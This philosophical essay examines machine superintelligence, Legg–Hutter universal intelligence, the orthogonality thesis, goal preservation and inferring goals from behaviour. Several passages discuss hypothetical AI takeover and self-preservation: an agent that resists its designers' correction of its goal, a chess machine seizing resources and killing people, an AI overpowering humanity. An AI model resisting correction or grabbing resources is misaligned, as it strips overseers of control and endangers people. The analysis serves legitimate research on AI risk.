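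Real machines may well have uneven profiles like this one. Genewein and colleagues note that, given ideal algorithms, the score should rise smoothly with computing power, but a particular system may be far above people at some tasks and below them at others. They also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure of usefulness and impact in our own. One remedy they mention is to count only tasks of present or future human interest, but doing so strictly would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A milder version would give such tasks more weight without excluding the rest.

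The definition of superintelligence mostly avoids the problem. If one agent does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it has the higher average with any nonzero weights. A machine that beat large teams of experts at virtually everything would nearly meet this condition. So the first premise is hard to defend for a person and a machine with different strengths, but the conclusion is about machines whose superiority would hardly depend on the weights.

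### How much room there is above people

The existence of a maximum level of intelligence does not guarantee that machines can exceed people. Hutter imagines a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. A perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn, so no machine could play more intelligently than a person who had learned it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. This takes so much computing that players can only approach it, and machines have come closer than any person.

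The real world is much richer than chess, which suggests that it leaves more room for machines to surpass people. Hutter also points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that this progression should stop near the human level. He acknowledges, however, that behaviour people once called irrational has often turned out to be rational for someone with the appropriate goal, so people may already be close to the best possible at achieving their goals. Hutter doubts this but cannot rule it out. Even if it were true, it would not give people a high Υ, which measures reward rather than success at one's own goals.

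The gap in score between people and AIXI could also be small for a different reason: simple environments carry most of the weight, and Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple ones. If people earned full reward in environments with 99% of the total weight, no agent could outscore them by more than 0.01. But the remaining 1% might include every scientific problem that people have failed to solve, so an agent with a slightly higher score could be far more powerful. Hutter makes a similar point about a society of agents close to AIXI, where a tiny lead in score might decide which of them survived.

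The size of a gap between scores also depends on the scale. Hutter considers replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I), which keeps all agents in the same order. Scores of 0.9 and 0.99 then become 10 and 100, and the maximum of 1 becomes infinite. He finds the original scale more plausible, since a perfect chess player does not seem infinitely better than a nearly perfect one. But neither scale measures what an agent could accomplish, so showing that people are *far* below the maximum in any sense that matters requires looking at what better agents could do.

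AI systems of late 2026 provide some of this evidence. Genewein and colleagues list several results, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones, and wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could give a user unauthorised control of a machine, and drafted repairs. These results show that machines can go beyond what people had achieved in fields that require long chains of reasoning. They are better evidence than a victory at chess, which has a small, fixed set of rules. They do not show that today's machines surpass people overall. Genewein and colleagues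 consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, with clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

### Whether computable agents can fill the range

AIXI's incomputability alone barely weakens the argument, because computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. How high an agent can score with realistic resources is a harder question.

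In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter looked for an agent at least as intelligent as any other agent with a given limit on computing time per turn. He settled for one that may use a constant multiple of that time. According to Legg, the resulting design is computable but still needs impossibly vast resources. AIXI's search through possible futures is one source of difficulty, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of turns it looks ahead. If an agent has ten possible actions in each turn, looking six turns ahead means comparing a million sequences of actions, even before counting the environment's possible responses. A much more modest version of AIXI ran on a computer, but it played only very small strategy games and looked at most eight turns ahead.

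Genewein and colleagues suggest a more promising route. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, and a good predictor of varied data has to find many of the regularities in it. This training can be seen as a limited version of the way AIXI weighs hypotheses. Adding search and planning would bring the system closer to AIXI as a whole. They call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they note that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic problem, and that better search methods have mattered more.

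Legg had already found a limit on computable agents in 2006. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows the programs unlimited time, memory and data, and asks whether one program could learn every sequence a computer can produce.

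No program can predict every sequence that programs can generate. For any predictor, another program can run it to get its next guess and then output the opposite. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and after that always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The other program outputs 1, so the predictor guesses 1. The program then outputs 0, so the predictor guesses 0. Continuing this way produces the very simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

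The program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor's own code and a few extra instructions. If those instructions take 100 bits, a 900-bit predictor will always fail on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,000 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to 1,000 bits must therefore have a complexity of more than 900 bits. Legg proves the general result that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. The same limit applies to agents that seek reward, since they have to predict the results of their actions.

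Legg's result rules out a short, elegant program with nearly the power of AIXI, but not a long one. Legg also proves that for any chosen level of complexity, there are predictors that can learn every sequence up to that level, and that they need be only slightly more complex than the sequences. But mathematics may not help researchers find them. Any given system of axioms has a level of complexity beyond which nobody can use it to prove that a particular predictor has this power, even if it does. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms this level is around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Researchers would therefore have to find very general predictors largely by experiment, which is how they have developed modern AI.

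The limit is also less relevant to practical problems than it first appears, because the sequences that only complex predictors can learn take an extraordinarily long time to compute. Legg shows that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, for all large enough n. That program is far too slow to use, but it shows that the need for complexity comes from sequences that hardly any real process could generate.

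Legg's result does not favour people over machines either. If a computer could in principle simulate a person's guesses, some simple program could defeat that person in the same way. Legg and Hutter argue that if someone proved an upper limit on Υ for feasible machines and people then scored above it, this would show that something in people is incomputable and makes a practical difference to their performance. They knew of no such limit, and of no evidence that any physical process is incomputable.

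### Whether anything would stop machines at the human level

Legg compares the belief that only people can be truly intelligent with vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special force that physics cannot explain. He argues that if the brain is a physical machine, it is unlikely to be the best one possible, because evolution worked under constraints that engineers do not share. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer in 2008 could use 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, while Legg gives 300 million metres per second for the wires on a chip. That is the speed of light, and signals in real wires are slower, but they are still far faster than signals in nerves. Machines can also combine specialised algorithms and copy what they have learned directly to other machines.

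Faster hardware does not necessarily mean greater intelligence. Hutter asks whether, of two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs, the faster one is more intelligent. Under Υ the two are equally intelligent, because the score counts turns rather than seconds. Extra speed raises the score only if the agent uses it to make better choices. Hutter notes that many learning algorithms level off below the best possible performance however much computing they get, and that there may be a limit to what even a very fast thinker can do with little information. Speed matters more in practice than in the score, because a rival can act or a disease can progress while an agent thinks. Genewein and colleagues include speed in their description of superintelligence for this or a similar reason.

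Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if one counts whole organisations of AI systems that share what they learn. Hutter is more cautious about whether larger groups are more intelligent. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

Physics sets limits too. Signals cannot travel faster than light, computation takes energy, and a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. Some problems take too long for any computer, and no program can solve certain others. Genewein and colleagues add that experiments on living things or economies may have to run in real time. Hutter replies that present computers are very far from the physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth could also level off well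 below the limits of intelligence, so rapid improvement would not necessarily end with an agent like AIXI.

All of this is consistent with the fourth premise, which requires only that machine intelligence not be capped at or just above the human level. The general limits of physics and computation give no reason to expect such a cap. The size of the human head and the energy in the human diet limited the brain, but these constraints do not apply to a data centre.

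Training data are a better reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. Present systems learn largely from text that people wrote, so they might learn to do little more than people can. Genewein and colleagues report an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, and they think superintelligence will probably require going beyond data from people. Systems could instead learn from simulations, by searching for better answers than they first gave, or by acting in the world. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that this can work where a computer can check the answers, since nobody had written those proofs before. It is less clear how well it would work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, as in politics or long-term planning.

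### Dates, feasibility and goals

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that machines far more intelligent than people are possible. Legg says that people might be unable to design and build one, and he does not try to predict when one might be built. In 2008, when most researchers considered the subject almost taboo, he wanted to show that the possibility was serious enough to prepare for.

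Genewein and colleagues discuss dates using trends in computing rather than the score. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold each year, which would mean a thousandfold increase over three more years. They do not know how much this would increase capability, and they acknowledge that present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. They also warn that a superintelligence might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate, because these tasks may be impossible even for a system that is better at them than people are.

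The argument doesn't imply anything about what goals such machines would have. Legg writes that "power amplifies intention", for good or ill. Hutter does make a prediction about goals, but he bases it on competition. If many artificial agents competed for limited computing resources, those that wanted more resources would spread and the others would die out, whatever goals their designers first gave them. Some goals would then be much more common than others among highly intelligent machines. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Anyone who combines that thesis with the argument for superintelligence must mean the same thing by "intelligence" in both, and some critics charge that people who combine them do not.

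## Whether general intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis rely on different meanings of "intelligence". They are interested in a conclusion that people often draw from the two together, that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might lead to human extinction. They reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

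1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means *general intelligence*, the full range of human mental abilities, which a superintelligence has to a greater degree. In the second, it must mean *instrumental intelligence*, the skill of finding means to given ends without judging the ends. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the second meaning. Because the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow. General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but some other part of it might lead a machine to change its goals.

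### Using one meaning in both premises

Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon expect that a machine with greater abilities could do the same. They list four ways to resist this:

- Intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals.
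- They can, but they would not.
- They would reflect, but never revise their goals.
- They would revise their goals, but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon answer all four by pointing out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that general intelligence allows an agent to revise its goals, but not that it forces the agent to. A single design for a generally intelligent machine that kept pursuing paperclips would be enough to support the orthogonality thesis.

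If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the second is fairly secure but the first is doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, yet it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon contrast such programs with a chess computer imagined by the researcher Stephen Omohundro. This computer works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and it might conclude that the safest course is to kill everyone. To become dangerous, it has to consider what outside the game affects its chances. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, and they consider it an important feature of general intelligence.

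They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame as the general does would stop before questioning its own goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo that has superhuman instrumental intelligence. People who warn of existential risk assume that this machine could realise that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They apparently also assume that it could not realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the machine the first kind of thought but not the second. They accept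 that there may be a continuum of notions of intelligence, but doubt that any is both general enough to make a machine dangerous and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection.

However, the general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and she could do this very well without ever asking whether the war was worth winning. Thinking about the whole war lets her drop an instrumental goal that no longer serves her final one. A final goal isn't a means to anything else, so the same reasoning gives her no grounds for dropping it. If winning is the Go machine's final goal, then the line between its two sets of thoughts is not arbitrary, because the first set contains only thoughts about how to win.

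The word "general" also covers two kinds of breadth. Legg and Hutter's definition requires breadth of subject matter ("a wide range of environments"), which AlphaGo lacks. A machine with this breadth could understand banks, power stations and people, and use that knowledge to win at Go. Müller and Cannon's objection depends on a second kind of breadth, which includes the ability to judge one's own goals. It is not obvious that a machine would need this ability to escape human control.

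### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it has people's abilities. He also agrees that it would act on any goal it adopted, because in AI a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. The remaining questions are whether it would reflect on its final goals and whether it would revise them.

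Häggström is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its goals. People seem to benefit from occasionally stepping back to consider their lives, and they do this more than other animals. He says that, extrapolating wildly, one might expect a superintelligence to do it even more, but he thinks this may depend on how its designers build it.

He gives a more definite answer about revising goals. Suppose a machine that wants only to maximise paperclips considers whether it would be better to want to preserve ecosystems. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips it expects from each. If it expects a million from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it will keep its goal, even though switching would be better for ecosystems, because it doesn't yet care about them.

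In Bostrom's view, keeping one's final goals is in a sense an even more fundamental instrumental goal than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something keeps pursuing its goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that this reasoning depends on how an agent evaluates the future. In their model, an agent chooses both an action and the utility function it will have in the next round. Consider again the machine that fills a bin with paperclips. A full bin is worth 1 a day, and if the machine works, the bin is full 80% of the time. The machine can also rewrite its utility function so that every outcome is worth 1. It would then have no reason to work, so suppose that the bin would stay empty. Over three days, without discounting, three types of agent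 would value the options differently:

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account that the rewrite will change its behaviour | 2.4 | 0 |
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 2.4 | 3 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its behaviour will stay the same | 2.4 | 2.4 |

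The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to whether its goal changes, so it might rewrite it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Hibbard had proved that at least one of an agent's best policies leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues go further and prove that under every one of a realistic agent's best policies, its actions remain the best ones by its original utility function. The agent may still alter itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

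Intelligence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its goal. Häggström's reply applies only to agents of the realistic type, but that is enough for the orthogonality thesis. The other types don't support Müller and Cannon either, because a hedonistic agent changes to the goal that is easiest to satisfy, which need not be a better one. A drawback of the realistic agent is that it would resist its designers' attempts to correct its goal if they had given it the wrong one.

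Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants to paint. She never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time, so Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational.

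A critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that this won't happen unless she keeps her goal. The critic seems right if Marian wants the wall to end up blue whatever she may want later. If she wants only to act each day on whatever goal she has that day, she has no reason to press the button. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and argues only that giving it up is not irrational. If Southan is right, intelligent machines might change their goals more often than Häggström expects, but the argument gives no reason to think that their new goals would be more ethical.

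The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". The orthogonality thesis also allows agents with goals of that kind, and people may be among them, so the thesis is compatible with people revising their aims.

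### Understanding a moral claim and accepting it

Häggström answers the Go example by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be accessible. An agent may be able to consider whether a claim is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider any moral claim that people can, but greater intelligence can make an agent less likely to accept a false claim. For example, an intelligent agent will not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

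One of the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For a machine whose only goal is winning at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility. The machine therefore judges the claim false, and its intelligence helps it reach that conclusion.

This reply works best for claims whose meaning depends on the agent's goal. Müller and Cannon also list the thought that world domination might cause suffering, which is an ordinary prediction that a superintelligence could accept whatever its goal. Another thought on their list is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Even a Go player might accept that, since inconsistent goals could make it lose games. The machine could therefore have many of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon say it could not have,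 and still have no reason to let them interfere with winning.

Häggström makes a similar point about moral terms with a fixed meaning. If "negative utility" meant more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine could conclude that killing everyone had negative utility, but this would not change its behavior, because its goal is to win at Go.

Häggström goes further and suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental, because all the reasoning in his examples serves some goal and he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't. He thinks people's readiness to change their aims may be a symptom of confusion about what they want. But someone can be confused about their final goal only if they have one, and he leaves open whether people do. His reply to Müller and Cannon needs only the weaker claim that an agent could be very good at pursuing its goals and have no use for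 questioning them.

Bostrom agrees that some apparent changes of goal may come from people learning what they already wanted, but he thinks other changes are real. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to value that child for its own sake, even though they don't particularly like children now. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who values another individual for their own sake. An artificial agent could also have a final goal such as becoming compassionate, which would give it a reason to change its other goals.

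### If moral knowledge can motivate

All of this assumes that no moral standard would move every sufficiently intelligent agent. Häggström calls the opposite possibility the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical, but concedes that if all three conditions held, most of his argument would fail. He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, which someone who accepted the three conditions would deny.

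*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) reports how philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality answered a 2020 survey. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only, for example, psychologically normal people, or on which other motives can override those judgements.

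Bostrom's replies to the objection from Hume's theory also apply here. An agent might have stronger desires, or might never form the beliefs that would motivate it. He adds another reply for the case where objective moral facts exist and anyone who fully understood them would act on them. Understanding them might require a faculty that prediction and planning do not, and an agent could be extremely good at planning without it.

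Müller and Cannon could object that such an agent would be worse than people at ethics, and so would not be a superintelligence. But Bostrom's definition requires superiority in *virtually* all domains, which leaves room for an exception. The argument for existential risk may not need even that much, since Dung points out that an AI might be able to overpower humanity if it were better than people only in strategically important areas. Being bad at moral philosophy would not make an AI safer if it were excellent at planning, persuasion and engineering.

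Dung accepts that intelligence and moral competence seem to be connected, citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. If the pattern is real, it suggests that intelligence affects people's conduct as well as their understanding. But nearly all people already have some concern for others, so we can't infer from the pattern whether intelligence could create such concern in a machine that had none.

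Dung then argues that a superintelligence could still do harm even if the strongest form of internalism is true. An amoralist can write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice but doesn't care at all about doing what is right. Strong internalists usually accept that there could be such people. They deny only that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is making a genuine moral judgement. In the same way, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

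A moral realist could argue that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement lacks an important kind of knowledge, and so is not fully intelligent. This would preserve the link between intelligence and morality only by definition, and a dangerous machine would be just as capable whether or not we called it fully intelligent.

Even if moral truth did motivate every superintelligence, people might not be safe. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's later work in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert as much matter as possible into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement of matter for producing pleasure, so it would kill everyone. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

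Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of asking how many different goals a superintelligence could settle on after reflection. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on almost any goal, whereas the three conditions suggest that there is only one. The true number might lie in between. Designers would then have less choice, but the goal they started with could still affect which goal the machine ended up with.

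Häggström concludes that the chance that the three conditions are true reduces the risk from superintelligent AI but does not eliminate it. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%, based on wider considerations he sets out elsewhere.

### Ethical reasoning in the Legg–Hutter score

Υ gives credit for ethical reasoning only in environments that reward it. Two environments could present the same series of moral dilemmas, with the first rewarding every answer in favour of keeping a promise and the second rewarding every answer in favour of breaking it. An agent that quickly learns which answers earn reward does well in both. An agent that concludes after careful thought that people should keep their promises, and always answers accordingly, gets full reward in the first and none in the second. If the two environments are weighted equally, it scores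 0.5, the same as the agent that only wants to go left.

An environment could reward good moral reasoning more directly, for instance by rewarding agreement with a panel of wise judges. But describing the judges would take many bits, so this environment would have very little weight. An agent that wanted only reward could also do just as well by learning to predict the judges' verdicts without sharing their concerns.

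AIXI does not evaluate whether its reward is worth having. Müller and Cannon, citing Fox and Shulman, note that it also has no way to revise its reward function. Inferring from this that intelligence doesn't include judging goals would beg the question, because Legg and Hutter had already chosen to measure intelligence by success at gaining reward.

Their definition can be used more modestly, to fix the meaning of a term. Almost all philosophers agree that practical rationality includes finding suitable means to one's ends. Some have argued that it includes nothing else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on this stronger claim, and readers who think intelligence also includes wisdom about ends can replace "intelligence" with "capability", meaning skill at prediction and planning across many subjects.

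With that change, the first premise is that people may build machines far more capable than themselves and be unable to control them. The second is that any level of capability can go with any goal. Both now use the same term in the same sense, so Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity no longer applies. The premises might still be false. In particular, a machine might be unable to become so capable across so many subjects without also coming to question its goals.

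An ideal agent can have a wide understanding of its situation without ever revising its goal. AIXI with a utility function is an example. Its hypotheses cover about as wide a range of possibilities as they can, including ones in which it can bribe an opponent and ones in which someone can turn it off, yet its goal stays fixed. A machine with limited computing power might still be unable to combine such wide understanding with a fixed goal.

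The practical disagreement is also smaller than Müller and Cannon's conclusion suggests. They say no one has yet given a sound argument that superintelligence poses an existential risk. But they accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could cause very serious damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

### When changing goals serves the old goal

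An agent that judges by its present goal will sometimes still decide to change that goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that captures a paperclip maximiser and can read the maximiser's goal. The captor offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the prisoner adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the prisoner and every paperclip it finds if the prisoner refuses. The prisoner expects more paperclips if it agrees, so it changes its goal.

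Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that probably hold in most such cases. The agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of its goal. Everitt and colleagues' proof excludes these cases because it assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has changed itself. Others who can see the agent's goal may respond to the change, and the agent will observe their response.

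In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100, or neither gets anything. Suppose two ordinary agents would split the money equally, but one agent is a machine that wants only paperclips and can make one for each dollar. The machine could visibly give itself a second goal, so that it also hates any deal that gives it less than $80. An ordinary opponent would then accept $20 rather than get nothing, and the machine could make 80 paperclips instead of 50, which is better by the standard of its original goal.

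The change is riskier if the opponent may have done the same, because two agents that both insist on $80 will get nothing. Let q be the probability that the opponent has made the change. The machine can expect 80(1 − q) paperclips if it changes its goal. If it doesn't, it can expect 50(1 − q) + 20q, since it gets $20 from an opponent that insists on $80. Changing is better when

80(1 − q) > 50(1 − q) + 20q

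which is true whenever q is below 0.6. A machine that expects to meet mostly ordinary opponents should therefore change its goal.

This example counts against the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which covers *every* environment. If opponents can read a machine's goal and few of them insist on $80, an intelligent machine that could alter itself would soon give up a pure desire for paperclips. The weak version requires only that high intelligence and such a goal can occur together in *some* environment. If opponents could not read the machine's goal, changing it would gain the machine nothing and might make it refuse profitable deals. A machine powerful enough to take the whole $100 would not need to bargain at all. In either environment, a highly intelligent machine could go on wanting only paperclips.

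The example also casts doubt on Miller and colleagues' prediction that closely matched competitors would end up with nearly identical goals. An agent does better by insisting on $80 only when fewer than 60% of agents do, so the population could settle at 60%, with both kinds of goal surviving. Each agent would then expect 32 paperclips per bargain, compared with 50 if nobody had changed. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this possibility with a similar example, in which some agents are aggressive and others passive.

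A series of changes to its goal can also lead an agent to oppose the goal it started with. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To build trust, both machines decide to value the two products equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while agreeing would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. If each item is worth half a point, war is worth 100 points and agreement 150, so both machines agree. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it approved each change according to the goal it had at the time.

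The machine could have protected its original goal by accepting the first change only on condition that any later change also served that goal. But its ally might then have trusted it less, knowing that the original goal still controlled how the machine could change.

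## Telling capability and goals apart in behaviour

A parent who loses at chess to a young child may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose, or may be half asleep and moving the pieces without trying to do either. All three could make the same moves. The orthogonality thesis concerns agents with goals of their own, so applying it to a real agent requires separating what the agent wants from how well it pursues its goals. Υ can't do this, because it gives low scores to capable agents that ignore reward.

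### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The person's policy is π = p(R). They assume that an observer knows how the person's world works and knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer must then recover p and R from π.

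The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so p(R) = π. Because this works for every R, knowing the policy does not rule out any reward function.

For a machine that always goes left, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

| What the machine wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
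| To go left | It takes the action with the highest reward |
| To go right | It takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Nothing | It goes left whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations for any policy, each combining a reward function with a planner that reproduces the policy. In the first, the reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner seeks the highest immediate reward. The second reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner seeks the lowest immediate reward. In the third, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner ignores rewards.

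An agent's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about its goals even when the observer knows that it plans perfectly. Doubling all its rewards would not change its best actions, but this ambiguity is harmless because the agent's preferences stay the same. Two different goals can also lead to the same action. Someone who walks to a distant bakery may want bread or exercise, and an observer could find out which by opening a bakery next door to the person's home. Tests like this fail when the observer knows nothing about how the person plans, because someone who wanted exercise might still choose the nearer bakery by mistake.

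This matters for building machines that help people get what they want. Suppose a machine must choose left or right for a person, and each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it chooses left when left is worth −1 and right is worth 1, the person loses 2, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin would still give an expected loss of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum when the reward function could be anything.

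If every planner counted as intelligent, the theorem would also make the orthogonality thesis trivially true. A chess champion's moves fit the goal of losing if the champion's planner is bad enough. To have any content, the thesis must require a planner that is good at achieving the goal it is given.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the Kolmogorov complexity of its planner and reward function as a pair, and show that the strange explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour.

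Suppose that, among all the pairs that fit a person's policy, the one with the shortest program takes a million bits. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, so a few extra instructions turn the program into one for the policy. A few more turn the policy into a planner that always returns it, together with a reward of zero. If the added instructions take 100 bits in total, the pair in which the person wants nothing takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Similar conversions produce the other two strange pairs.

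Any explanation of behaviour in terms of a planner and a reward function has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. Then −p with the reward function −R produces the same policy as p with R. Reversing two signs takes very few instructions, so the explanation that someone loves their children and plans sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that they hate their children and plan perversely.

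These results assume that the programming language can express the conversions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and all others have very long codes. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The choice of reference machine for Υ raises the same problem.

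The proof shows only that the strange pairs are *close* to the simplest. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as it halves an environment's weight in Υ, a slightly shorter explanation can be far more probable. The correct pair could therefore still be far more probable than the strange ones, but the proof gives no reason to expect this. Which of two explanations is a few bits shorter may also depend on the language they are written in.

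Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably longer than the strange ones, because it has to separate a person's errors from their preferences. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes this behaviour, but the correct pair must also specify how much of each offer was a mistake. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think the separation takes a lot of information beyond the policy. They don't prove this, since a proof would require a definition of the correct pair.

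People nevertheless judge one another's aims every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. One such assumption would be that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want. It rules out the explanation that a parent hates their children but chooses actions that work against that hatred.

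### Optimisation power

A tester who already knows an agent's goal can avoid the theorem and ask only how well the agent achieves it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a measure for this in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It takes a ranking of the possible outcomes, from worst to best for the agent, and counts how many are at least as good as the one that happened. If N outcomes are possible and M of them rank at least as high as outcome x, then the optimisation power of x is

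OP(x) = log₂(N / M)

An agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the chance that a random choice would do as well.

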